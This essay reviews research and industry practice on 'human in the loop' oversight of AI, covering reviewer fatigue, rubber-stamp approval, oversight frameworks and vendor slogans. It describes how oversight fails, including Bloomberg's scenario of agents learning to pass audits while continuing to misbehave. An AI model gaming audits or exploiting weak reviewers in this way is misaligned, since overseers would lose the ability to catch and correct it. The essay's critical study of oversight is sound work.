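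The case of nH Predict supports this objection. UnitedHealth says that doctors decide and the algorithm serves as a guide, which would be AI in the loop in Natarajan and colleagues' sense. Describing the same software and staff, the plaintiffs say that the algorithm decided and the doctors went along with it. Natarajan and colleagues are right to ask who controls the decision, but a company can put "AI in the loop" or Accenture's "human in the lead" on its website as easily as "human in the loop".

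### Measuring the reviewer's power

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose that companies test the reviewer, but they do not challenge the metaphor itself. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that looks supervised although the reviewer "lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". They want companies to replace the nominal claim that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of "reviewing power", meaning whether the reviewer has the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to disagree.

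They propose that a company set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and give reviewers the original evidence. The company would also name someone responsible for the safety of the whole system, define how a reviewer can override or escalate a case, and decide in advance what level of failure would lead it to withdraw the system. It would then record the average review time per case, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many planted errors they find.

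The planted errors are the best part of the proposal. Deloitte could have put five invented books into a reference list and counted how many its reviewers found. The other figures are harder to interpret. A low override rate may mean careless reviewers or a good model, as with the Spanish police and VioGén, and a company that set a target for overrides would repeat naviHealth's mistake in reverse. It helps that Kasneci and Kasneci ask for the quality of overrides as well as their number. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often oversight is fictional or whether these remedies would fix it.

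A test must also match what the reviewer is supposed to approve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. Someone might approve "book the cheapest flight to Madrid" and never see that the agent entered the wrong month. The paper recommends measuring whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it requires, and whether the situation recovers, none of which an approval button proves.

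Even a reviewer who passes may not stay good at the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. Users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention, which researchers call "approval fatigue", and experienced programmers start treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Some of this evidence is early and self-reported, but it agrees with what Bainbridge predicted about operators who get too little practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make the user think, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating staff. They keep the phrase "human in the loop" only if the human can "independently see into the loop".

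Companies may also be reluctant to pay for reviewers who use their power. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates "ceremonial" sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. It says that a procedure can't guarantee the willingness to bear the cost of an override. It adds that most independent evaluations of oversight have used simulated conditions.

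### The applicant's point of view

All these tests concern the reviewer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the person the decision affects. Ji accepts that good work in the field already rejects the idea that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard, but says it still focuses on whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgement. Ji would ask whether the person affected "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision.

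The loan shows why this is a separate question. Even if the bank gave its officer plenty of time, all the documents and full authority, and the officer found every planted error, the applicant might still get a two-line letter and have no way to point out that the payslip the bank relied on was from her old job. Frances Walter had an appeal, but it took more than a year and her savings ran out first. Wilson and colleagues note in passing that people rarely describe those subject to a decision as "in the loop", and they plan to study outcomes for those affected as well as the work of reviewers.

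Ji's criticism applies to some people more than others. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and researchers on "recourse" study how to tell a refused applicant what she could change, such as asking for €6,000 instead of €8,000. Ji calls this work a major advance but says it starts too late, after someone has decided what counts as a good outcome. Ji is mostly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career, where AI can make one future seem more certain than it is. For a loan, it is probably more useful to make the modest demand that the applicant should be able to learn why the bank refused her, and correct it, before the refusal harms her.

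### Can a familiar phrase be defined properly?

The obvious reply to Wilson and colleagues is that people already know the phrase, so defining it would be easier than replacing it. *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that the approach depends on defining the loop, stating why a human should be in it, and having a process to deal with that person's biases. The reason for including a human determines who is suitable. The bank needs a credit officer to catch misread payslips, but it needs an analyst who can see thousands of decisions to find out whether the model treats one town unfairly.

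Darapaneni and colleagues show that "in", "on" and "over" the loop can have distinct meanings, each with known weaknesses. Honest definitions may also show that nobody is in the loop. They consider it impossible for a person to approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Someone who monitors the agent needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, and someone who reviews it from above needs a record of what it did.

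Gaube and colleagues offer the most complete answer, a framework that twenty researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law developed after a seminar in Germany in 2025. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

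The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides that oversight into at least three layers. At the bank, an officer would correct a single refusal before the letter goes out (real-time oversight). An analyst would look for drift over several months and have the model retrained (systemic oversight). A compliance officer would enforce the law and the bank's contracts. Each could pass a problem to the others.

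For each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also ask whether the overseers are able to act and whether intervention is feasible in the circumstances. These conditions separate failures that "no human in the loop" would group together. Deloitte's reviewers could have found the information in any library catalogue but didn't notice the problem. The Amazon engineer saw the AI tool's advice and misjudged it. NaviHealth's case managers could see that a patient needed longer and had the authority to approve it, but they could lose their jobs for doing so.

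The framework also sets out what a company should expect from a reviewer. She may only have to take over when the AI fails, or she may have to detect its errors. The most demanding aim is for her and the AI together to outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for this and mostly didn't find it. A bank that needs a reviewer to detect serious errors should count how many she finds.

The framework includes a template for documenting all this, which Gaube and colleagues tried out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This practical benefit is evidence of better planning, but not yet of fewer wrong decisions. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems with many interacting agents.

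Ji's objection still applies to the template. Although the template mentions people "affected by the AI system", its questions are about their competence, authority, duties and aims when using the system. These questions suit an operator better than a rejected applicant. A bank could add a question about what the applicant can see and contest.

The reply therefore partly succeeds. A company can use "human in the loop" honestly if it also says who does what. But Gaube and colleagues hardly need the phrase, and a bank that had completed their template would need it only as a heading.

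### Which complaints concern words?

Dropping "human in the loop" would answer only the complaints about wording. If a company deleted the phrase from its website and changed nothing else, customers could no longer mistake information for control because of it, and engineers could stop arguing about who belongs in the loop. But naviHealth's case managers would still have had their 1% target, and the code reviewers in He and colleagues' study would still have had twice as many changes to read. Fixing those problems means changing the systems, which costs money.

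The evidence for the complaints about systems is much stronger than the evidence for the complaints about the phrase. Wilson and colleagues cite research on how metaphors influence the way people think about AI, but they don't test whether "human in the loop" makes anyone trust a system more. A fairly easy test would be to give two groups the same description of a loan model, one with the phrase and one without, and ask how safe the model sounds.

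Even so, the wording matters in practice when a buyer or regulator accepts it as an answer and stops asking questions. Wilson and colleagues are right that "human in the loop" makes this easy, but "human in the lead" and "AI in the loop" make it just as easy, so a plain description is a better replacement. The bank could write that a credit officer reads every refusal before it goes out, has 25 minutes for each, and found 16 of the 20 errors planted in the last test. It could also name the department that will explain or correct a refusal. These figures are invented, but a bank could take real ones from its work records and from a test on old files.

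## How industry has received the old phrase and its replacements

Few companies describe their human reviewers in that much detail. Many still say "human in the loop", some have adopted other phrases, and several consultants and software vendors have criticized the original in the trade press. The number of critical articles is a poor measure of opinion, because a vendor or consultant may write one partly to find customers. Knowing what each speaker sells or is responsible for helps in judging their views.

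### Accountants, who sign their work

Accounting firms sign their work and clients can sue them over it, so they have good reason to say that people supervise their AI. Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* collected several firms' definitions of "human in the loop" in July 2024. KPMG's was the broadest. Aisha Tahirkheli, a managing director for trusted AI, said the phrase meant that AI assistants "aren't left to operate entirely on their own", and that everyone in the firm serves as a human in the loop.

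KPMG backed this up with compulsory staff training and a council that tested the firm's AI models and checked a dashboard daily for signs of improper use. Anyone who used an AI assistant was responsible for its output and had to review it before using it for any business purpose. KPMG could therefore say who was responsible for a particular piece of work, although a client wouldn't learn this from hearing that everyone was in the loop.

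RSM, another large firm, said that the person who uses the AI reviews its recommendations first, followed by a senior colleague on the project and then a manager, director or partner. Tax specialists also review papers that AI drafts on tax positions. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. But adding reviewers doesn't guarantee more checking, because each may assume that an earlier one looked up the sources. At Pinsent Masons, the supervisors didn't know that the junior lawyer had used AI.

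OJ Laos, who directs the AI lab at a third firm, Armanino, was unimpressed by the phrase. He said every firm has somebody who reviews AI output and answers for it, and he compared the claim to calling something "all natural". RSM's digital leader similarly said that the firm reviews work the same way whether or not staff used AI. For accountants, the phrase is largely a new name for a duty they already had. It is therefore easy to keep, but clients learn little from it about how one firm's review differs from another's.

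### When correcting takes longer than approving

Some of the people Accounting Today interviewed doubted that reviewers would check and correct the AI's work. Enrico Palmerino, chief executive of the accounting-software company Botkeeper, said that correcting an AI's suggestion might take 5 to 15 minutes, so people often leave it uncorrected. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, said that people doing a routine task just "click and click" without thinking.

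A tool at Armanino shows how this could affect more than one entry. The tool sorts tens of thousands of transactions for a cash-flow forecast and gives each a confidence score. Staff look hardest at the entries with low scores. When they leave an entry unchanged, that trains the model to give later ones higher scores. Laos regards this as an improvement, which it is if staff read the entry. If they skipped an entry that was wrong, the model will give the same mistake a higher score next time, and staff will be less likely to look closely at it.

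Botkeeper removed its reviewers in stages. At first its staff checked every recommendation. Later they checked only transactions where the software was less than 99% confident, and by April 2024 nobody checked individual transactions. Suppose the software is at least 99% confident about 900 of a client's 1,000 monthly transactions. If the scores are accurate, at most nine of those 900 will be wrong on average, and even at the middle stage nobody would have looked for them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the errors as well as their number.

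Palmerino said the software still worked within a long list of limits. He used "human in the loop" for one specific arrangement, so he could say when it ended. KPMG uses the phrase more broadly, which makes it harder to say when a human is no longer in the loop. Controllers Council, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 10 April 2026, says KPMG plans to remove humans from routine audit testing so that they can concentrate on more complicated tasks. "Orchestration agents", each potentially managing more than 20 other agents, would handle the tests.

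An undated article, NJBIZ's *How AI is transforming New Jersey's accounting firms*, quotes a KPMG representative as saying that the firm's professionals review each AI insight under a "human-in-the-loop model". The two statements are compatible only if people review the results of the testing and leave the individual tests to the agents. This might not make the audit worse, since agents could test more payroll records than junior accountants can. But a client who heard the same phrase throughout would have no way of knowing about the change.

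The people who prepare accounts seem more cautious than their auditors. In July, KPMG (2026) reported that most finance leaders considered AI manageable when it supports a person's decision, but thought AI that carries out financial controls by itself was a challenge for today's audit frameworks. They therefore strongly emphasized human-in-the-loop controls for almost all uses.

Vendors who sell to accountants also defend human involvement. In *Who's Accountable When AI Goes Wrong?*, Whitmire, who runs the accounting software company FloQast, writes that responsibility for AI-generated figures will ultimately rest with finance leaders and their teams. He is probably right about who will have to explain a wrong figure, but a customer who agrees might still want a contract that covers faults in the software. Another developer who sells to accountants warns, in Accounting Today's *The AI revolution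 in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, that removing humans from the loop is the fastest way to destroy the profession.

### Engineers expect to approve less and monitor more

People who build software with AI often treat human approval as a temporary stage. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, telecoms and defence. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop.

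One interviewee, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, said people still check everything because of what he called the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. If eight answers in ten are right and nobody knows which two are wrong, somebody has to check all ten. Across the business-software companies in the study, the amount of checking was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

One retail bank's policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system. The interviewee from that bank complained that staff copied AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from. Such a rule can protect customers only when the bank knows someone has used AI.

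A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies said that companies should keep people in the loop at first and move them to monitoring gradually, as confidence in the system grows. In his example, a $5 million vehicle had done well under close supervision, and engineers gave it more independence without first repeating the controlled tests. In the trial that followed, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency shutdown had to stop it.

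The defence interviewee said the law in his country kept humans in the loop for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do. He expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

The study can't show how common these views are. Bosch and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and chose senior people who already worked with generative AI. Those people know the engineering problems well, but they may be more optimistic about automation than the staff who would have to monitor it.

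Companies outside software development are making the same change. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT-services company Cognizant, says people there must approve certain agent transactions, based on criteria such as legal review or ethics. As Cognizant trusts the agents more, it lets them act alone and brings in a person for unusual cases, which another agent may identify. In pharmaceuticals, PharmaTimes (2026) recommends a fixed division, with a human in the loop for critical tasks and a human on the loop for routine ones.

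Monitoring has its own critics. *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, from Carnegie Council, an organisation that studies ethics in international affairs, argues that people get bored supervising autonomous systems and can't do it actively for long without increasing the risk. Many systems also act too fast for a person to challenge them, and network delays make this worse when the person is far away. A company therefore can't treat monitoring as an easier job to give people once the difficult period of approval has ended, though these objections don't mean that Cognizant should have people approve everything.

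### Oversight that nobody planned as a checkpoint

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as more complicated than approval or monitoring, which both suggest that a person oversees the system from one fixed position. The study draws on diaries by two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot and on interviews with eight AI experts.

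The engineers first built the chatbot to answer from the company's manuals, but its answers often differed from what experienced support staff did. They redesigned it around procedures that people had written, and gave support staff a tool for updating topics and recording questions the chatbot couldn't answer. The staff improved its answers but didn't approve each one, so by the strict definition they weren't in the loop. They still probably prevented more bad advice than a hurried approver would have.

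Suksakul and colleagues conclude that oversight work recurs throughout a system's life, and that people negotiate who has authority based on expertise and circumstances, often beyond their formal roles. This flexibility may help a team find mistakes, but it also makes it harder to tell a customer afterwards who was in charge, so a company that works this way still needs to name someone as in charge. The study relies on one project and a few interviews, so it is better evidence of how oversight can work than of how it usually works.

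### The critics and what they sell

The harshest attack is Gurtu's (2026) *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, which argues that most vendors ship a dashboard that somebody could theoretically check, attached to a system too fast for anyone to monitor. Gurtu thinks a real human in the loop needs approval points before important actions, detailed records, and the ability to interrupt an action in progress.

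Gurtu defines "human in the loop" strictly, but he recommends "governed autonomy" instead. Agents would act by themselves within limits, and people could inspect, stop and reverse what they did. By the definitions used so far, this is mostly a human on the loop. Gurtu is co-founder and chief executive of Airrived, and he offers its approach to governing agents as an example of how to do this well. He has an interest in persuading buyers that approval is too slow and that rival vendors' assurances are empty.

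His advice that buyers ask a vendor to show the loop working live, in the middle of an action, is still good, and a buyer could ask Airrived for the same demonstration. He predicts that most vendors would fail but gives no figures. A successful demonstration would show only that a person can stop the agent when everyone is watching, so the buyer would still need to know who monitors it overnight.

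TechTarget quotes Dan Leiva, whose company CXAmplify advises executives on AI. He calls "human in the loop" a meaningless phrase, like "sign this form" when nobody reads the form. He would let agents decide clear-cut matters such as package routing, have a person review exceptions such as a disputed return, and reserve legal and ethical decisions for people. He says the company should then name a person who can stop the process without penalty, which naviHealth's case managers could not do.

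Fern Halper, an industry analyst who founded AI Foundations Group, told TechTarget that companies use "human in the loop" for reassurance without defining the human's role. She distinguishes someone who reasons about the work from someone who reviews it and clicks "approve". She also worries about call centres where AI takes the simple calls and people get only the difficult ones, because new staff never learn the process they must step in to fix.

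Halper connects the complaint about morale with the complaint about control. She says that reviewing a pile of poor AI output isn't engaging, and that people end up trusting what they see. If she is right, dull work is a safety problem as well as a morale problem. That gives companies a reason to change the work, for instance by letting call-centre staff handle some cases from start to finish.

Jason Bloomberg, whose firm Intellyx advises business leaders and technology vendors, gives the longest list of faults in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026). Most of the dozen he names are familiar from the cases above. A less familiar one is "studying for the test", in which agents that understand how an audit works could learn to pass it while continuing to misbehave. He also describes "governance lag", in which an agent acts within seconds while the people responsible are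 still arranging a meeting.

Bloomberg finds the usual remedies necessary but insufficient. They include stricter permissions, better dashboards, and *jidoka*, a manufacturing principle that lets any worker stop production on spotting a defect. He argues that every remedy slows agents down, limits them or requires more staff, and that the business, which wants the opposite, will get its way.

Bloomberg proposes "automation in the loop", in which AI assists people and never makes decisions that directly affect the business. This is close to the "AI in the loop" that researchers had already proposed, and stricter than any of the remedies he rejects, so the same commercial pressure should lead companies to abandon it sooner. He partly recognises this, saying that senior executives have to accept the approach first. But executives willing to give up that much speed could also afford enough reviewers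 to make a human in the loop work.

### Arguments from government

Arthur Sidney, who wrote the opinion piece on FedScoop, is a lawyer and AI governance adviser in Washington and a former chief counsel to a member of Congress. He too sells advice, but he doesn't offer a new phrase. He argues that governance starts long before anyone reviews a decision, when an agency chooses what to buy and decides who may suspend it. An official can't pause a system that came without a pause function, however carefully they review its output.

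GovLoop's *Why Human-in-the-Loop Is the Architecture for Government AI* defends the phrase. It accepts that AI can read thousands of documents or pick out anomalies unattended, and says that where a person has to take part becomes clearer when AI moves from analysis to action. This is compatible with Sidney's argument, which is about what that person needs from the agency.

The distinction matters because American states are writing human review into their rules for government AI. An article in Tech Policy Press describes progress in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, whose new frameworks also include inventories and impact assessments. It warns that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgement if they make oversight the main safeguard without studying how AI changes people's decisions. Ben Green made the same objection to earlier policies.

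### "Human at the helm"

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, replaced "human in the loop" with "human at the helm". Its *How we’re combining human and machine intelligence for the AI era* says it is sometimes unrealistic for people to review every AI output, so the human at the helm instead uses controls over the whole system and concentrates on cases that need judgement.

The phrase "humans at the helm" is older than Accenture's campaign for "humans in the lead". Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, discussed it in an August 2025 podcast episode, Thriving on Overload's *Paula Goldman on trust patterns, intentional orchestration, enhancing human connection*. She later compared it with "human in the loop" in CXOTalk's *Salesforce’s Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, while discussing how companies decide what to give to agents.

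Salesforce's reason, which has little to do with morale, is that people will not see everything. Admitting this is more candid than claiming that a human checks each output. Most of what Salesforce describes puts people above the loop. Its Audit Trail control, for example, collects users' thumbs-down ratings and records how often they edit an output before using it, so that a manager can spot patterns.

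In the loan example, such a record would show how often the bank's officers edited the system's refusal letters. It would contain nothing from the applicant, because she doesn't use the software. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, a low number of edits wouldn't show how carefully the officers had read the letters.

Another Salesforce post uses the same phrase for more specific features. A user must confirm an AI-written email before saving or sending it. The "send" button is the same colour as the "edit" button, so the design doesn't push people to send a message unread. When the software suggests a group of customers for a marketing campaign, it leaves demographic categories such as age or sex unticked by default, to reduce stereotyping.

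These changes are modest, but a customer can check that they exist. Requiring confirmation before each email also puts a human back in the loop in the strict sense. "Human at the helm" therefore covers both someone who approves a single message and someone who reviews a million of them through a dashboard. McKinsey likewise uses "above the loop" for two different jobs. In its posts, Salesforce reports no test of whether the buttons or the confirmation step help people catch more errors.

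Accountants have begun to borrow the slogan "human in the lead". An opinion piece in Accounting Today, which has a section called "From human in the loop to human in the lead", recommends that firms teach staff to ask what assumption drives an output and what data could mislead the model. Asking those questions would make an accountant a better reviewer whichever phrase the firm used.

### The people who would do the checking

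The TechTarget and Accounting Today articles give the views of executives, advisers and an academic, but not of anyone whose daily job is to check AI output. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reporting such workers' views. It draws on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and other professionals in or around the British public sector. The interviews took place between June and August 2025 and focused on services for children with special educational needs.

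Participants wanted a human in the loop. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker hadn't read the summary, her client might not have received the right care plan. Another said that AI shouldn't make decisions that affect things like benefits payments. To these participants, the phrase meant professional judgement that they wanted to keep, whereas Sweet complained that it inspires nobody.

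Several of them also described a widespread fear that AI would replace or undercut public servants who are already poorly paid. Sweet is right that such fears exist, but the interviews suggest more practical remedies than a slogan. Staff were learning to use AI secretly and without formal training, and one participant said the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

Participants also described what Lyu and colleagues call a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing AI lacks the authority or ability to act. A moral crumple zone begins with this mismatch. For example, a council might hold a special-needs officer responsible when any AI-drafted plan gives a child the wrong support, even though the software supplier controls the features and senior managers decide how many plans she handles.

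Seventeen interviews can't represent public servants, let alone workers in general. A survey cited by Salesforce offers some broader evidence that people value oversight, with 63% of workers worldwide saying that human oversight would build their trust in AI. But Salesforce sells controls for that purpose, and the figure doesn't show which kind of oversight would satisfy workers or what they would like to call it.

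The newsletter Product Picnic takes the workers' side more bluntly. It calls the phrase a thought-terminating cliché and argues that people who rely on a language model to produce something don't understand the result well enough to check it. It blames executives who tell staff to work out how to check the output themselves. A company could answer this criticism by showing what training and time it gives staff for checking.

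### What the surveys measure

In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* report for 2026, which TechTarget cites, 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. The gap is plausible, but Deloitte sells advice on AI, respondents rated their own governance, and the other 79% may well have had some rules. The invented citations from Deloitte's Australian firm also show that written rules don't guarantee careful review.

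Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, published a survey with a similar message in April 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* that the survey found an "AI proof gap" between companies' investment in AI and their accountability for it. The executive who presented the finding runs the firm's advisory business.

Avalara, which sells tax software, surveyed more than 1,500 senior finance leaders in the US, the UK, India and Australia, all with recent experience of AI agents. More than 90% felt moderate to significant career pressure to show that agents were producing good results, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*, from July 2026. Most answers suggested that companies often valued speed over governance and accountability.

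Technology leaders face similar pressure. CIO Dive cites an April survey by the AI company Writer in which 61% feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the move to AI. This is a fear of moving too slowly rather than of being blamed for a particular mistake. The same article says that companies hold chief information officers responsible even though they often can't see all the AI tools in use, and often don't choose the vendors or set up the records.

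An executive in this position is somewhat like Elish's safety driver, but she has more power. She can refuse to approve a system, ask for better records or take the problem to the board. Judging by the Avalara figures, she might hesitate to insist on a slower review because her career may depend on a fast result.

### Whether new wording changed anything

None of these companies offers a clear case of a new phrase changing a contract, a policy or a job description. Salesforce comes closest. It lists its acceptable-use policy among its human-at-the-helm measures, and that policy requires customers to tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system. But Salesforce doesn't claim that the phrase led to this requirement. The requirement also concerns disclosure and gives no employee the power to stop the system.

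A bank could easily change the wording without changing the job. Suppose it rewrites a credit officer's job description from "reviews refusals proposed by the model" to "leads AI-supported lending decisions". If she still handles 300 files a day and needs her manager's permission to override the model's score, the new description is less accurate than the old one. Limiting her to 20 files a day and letting her hold back any refusal letter would be an improvement, but the bank could do that and keep the word "reviews".

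Botkeeper first stopped having people check each transaction, and Palmerino then said that the company no longer had a human in the loop. Customers might not have liked the decision, but they could understand what had changed and decide whether to check the accounts themselves.
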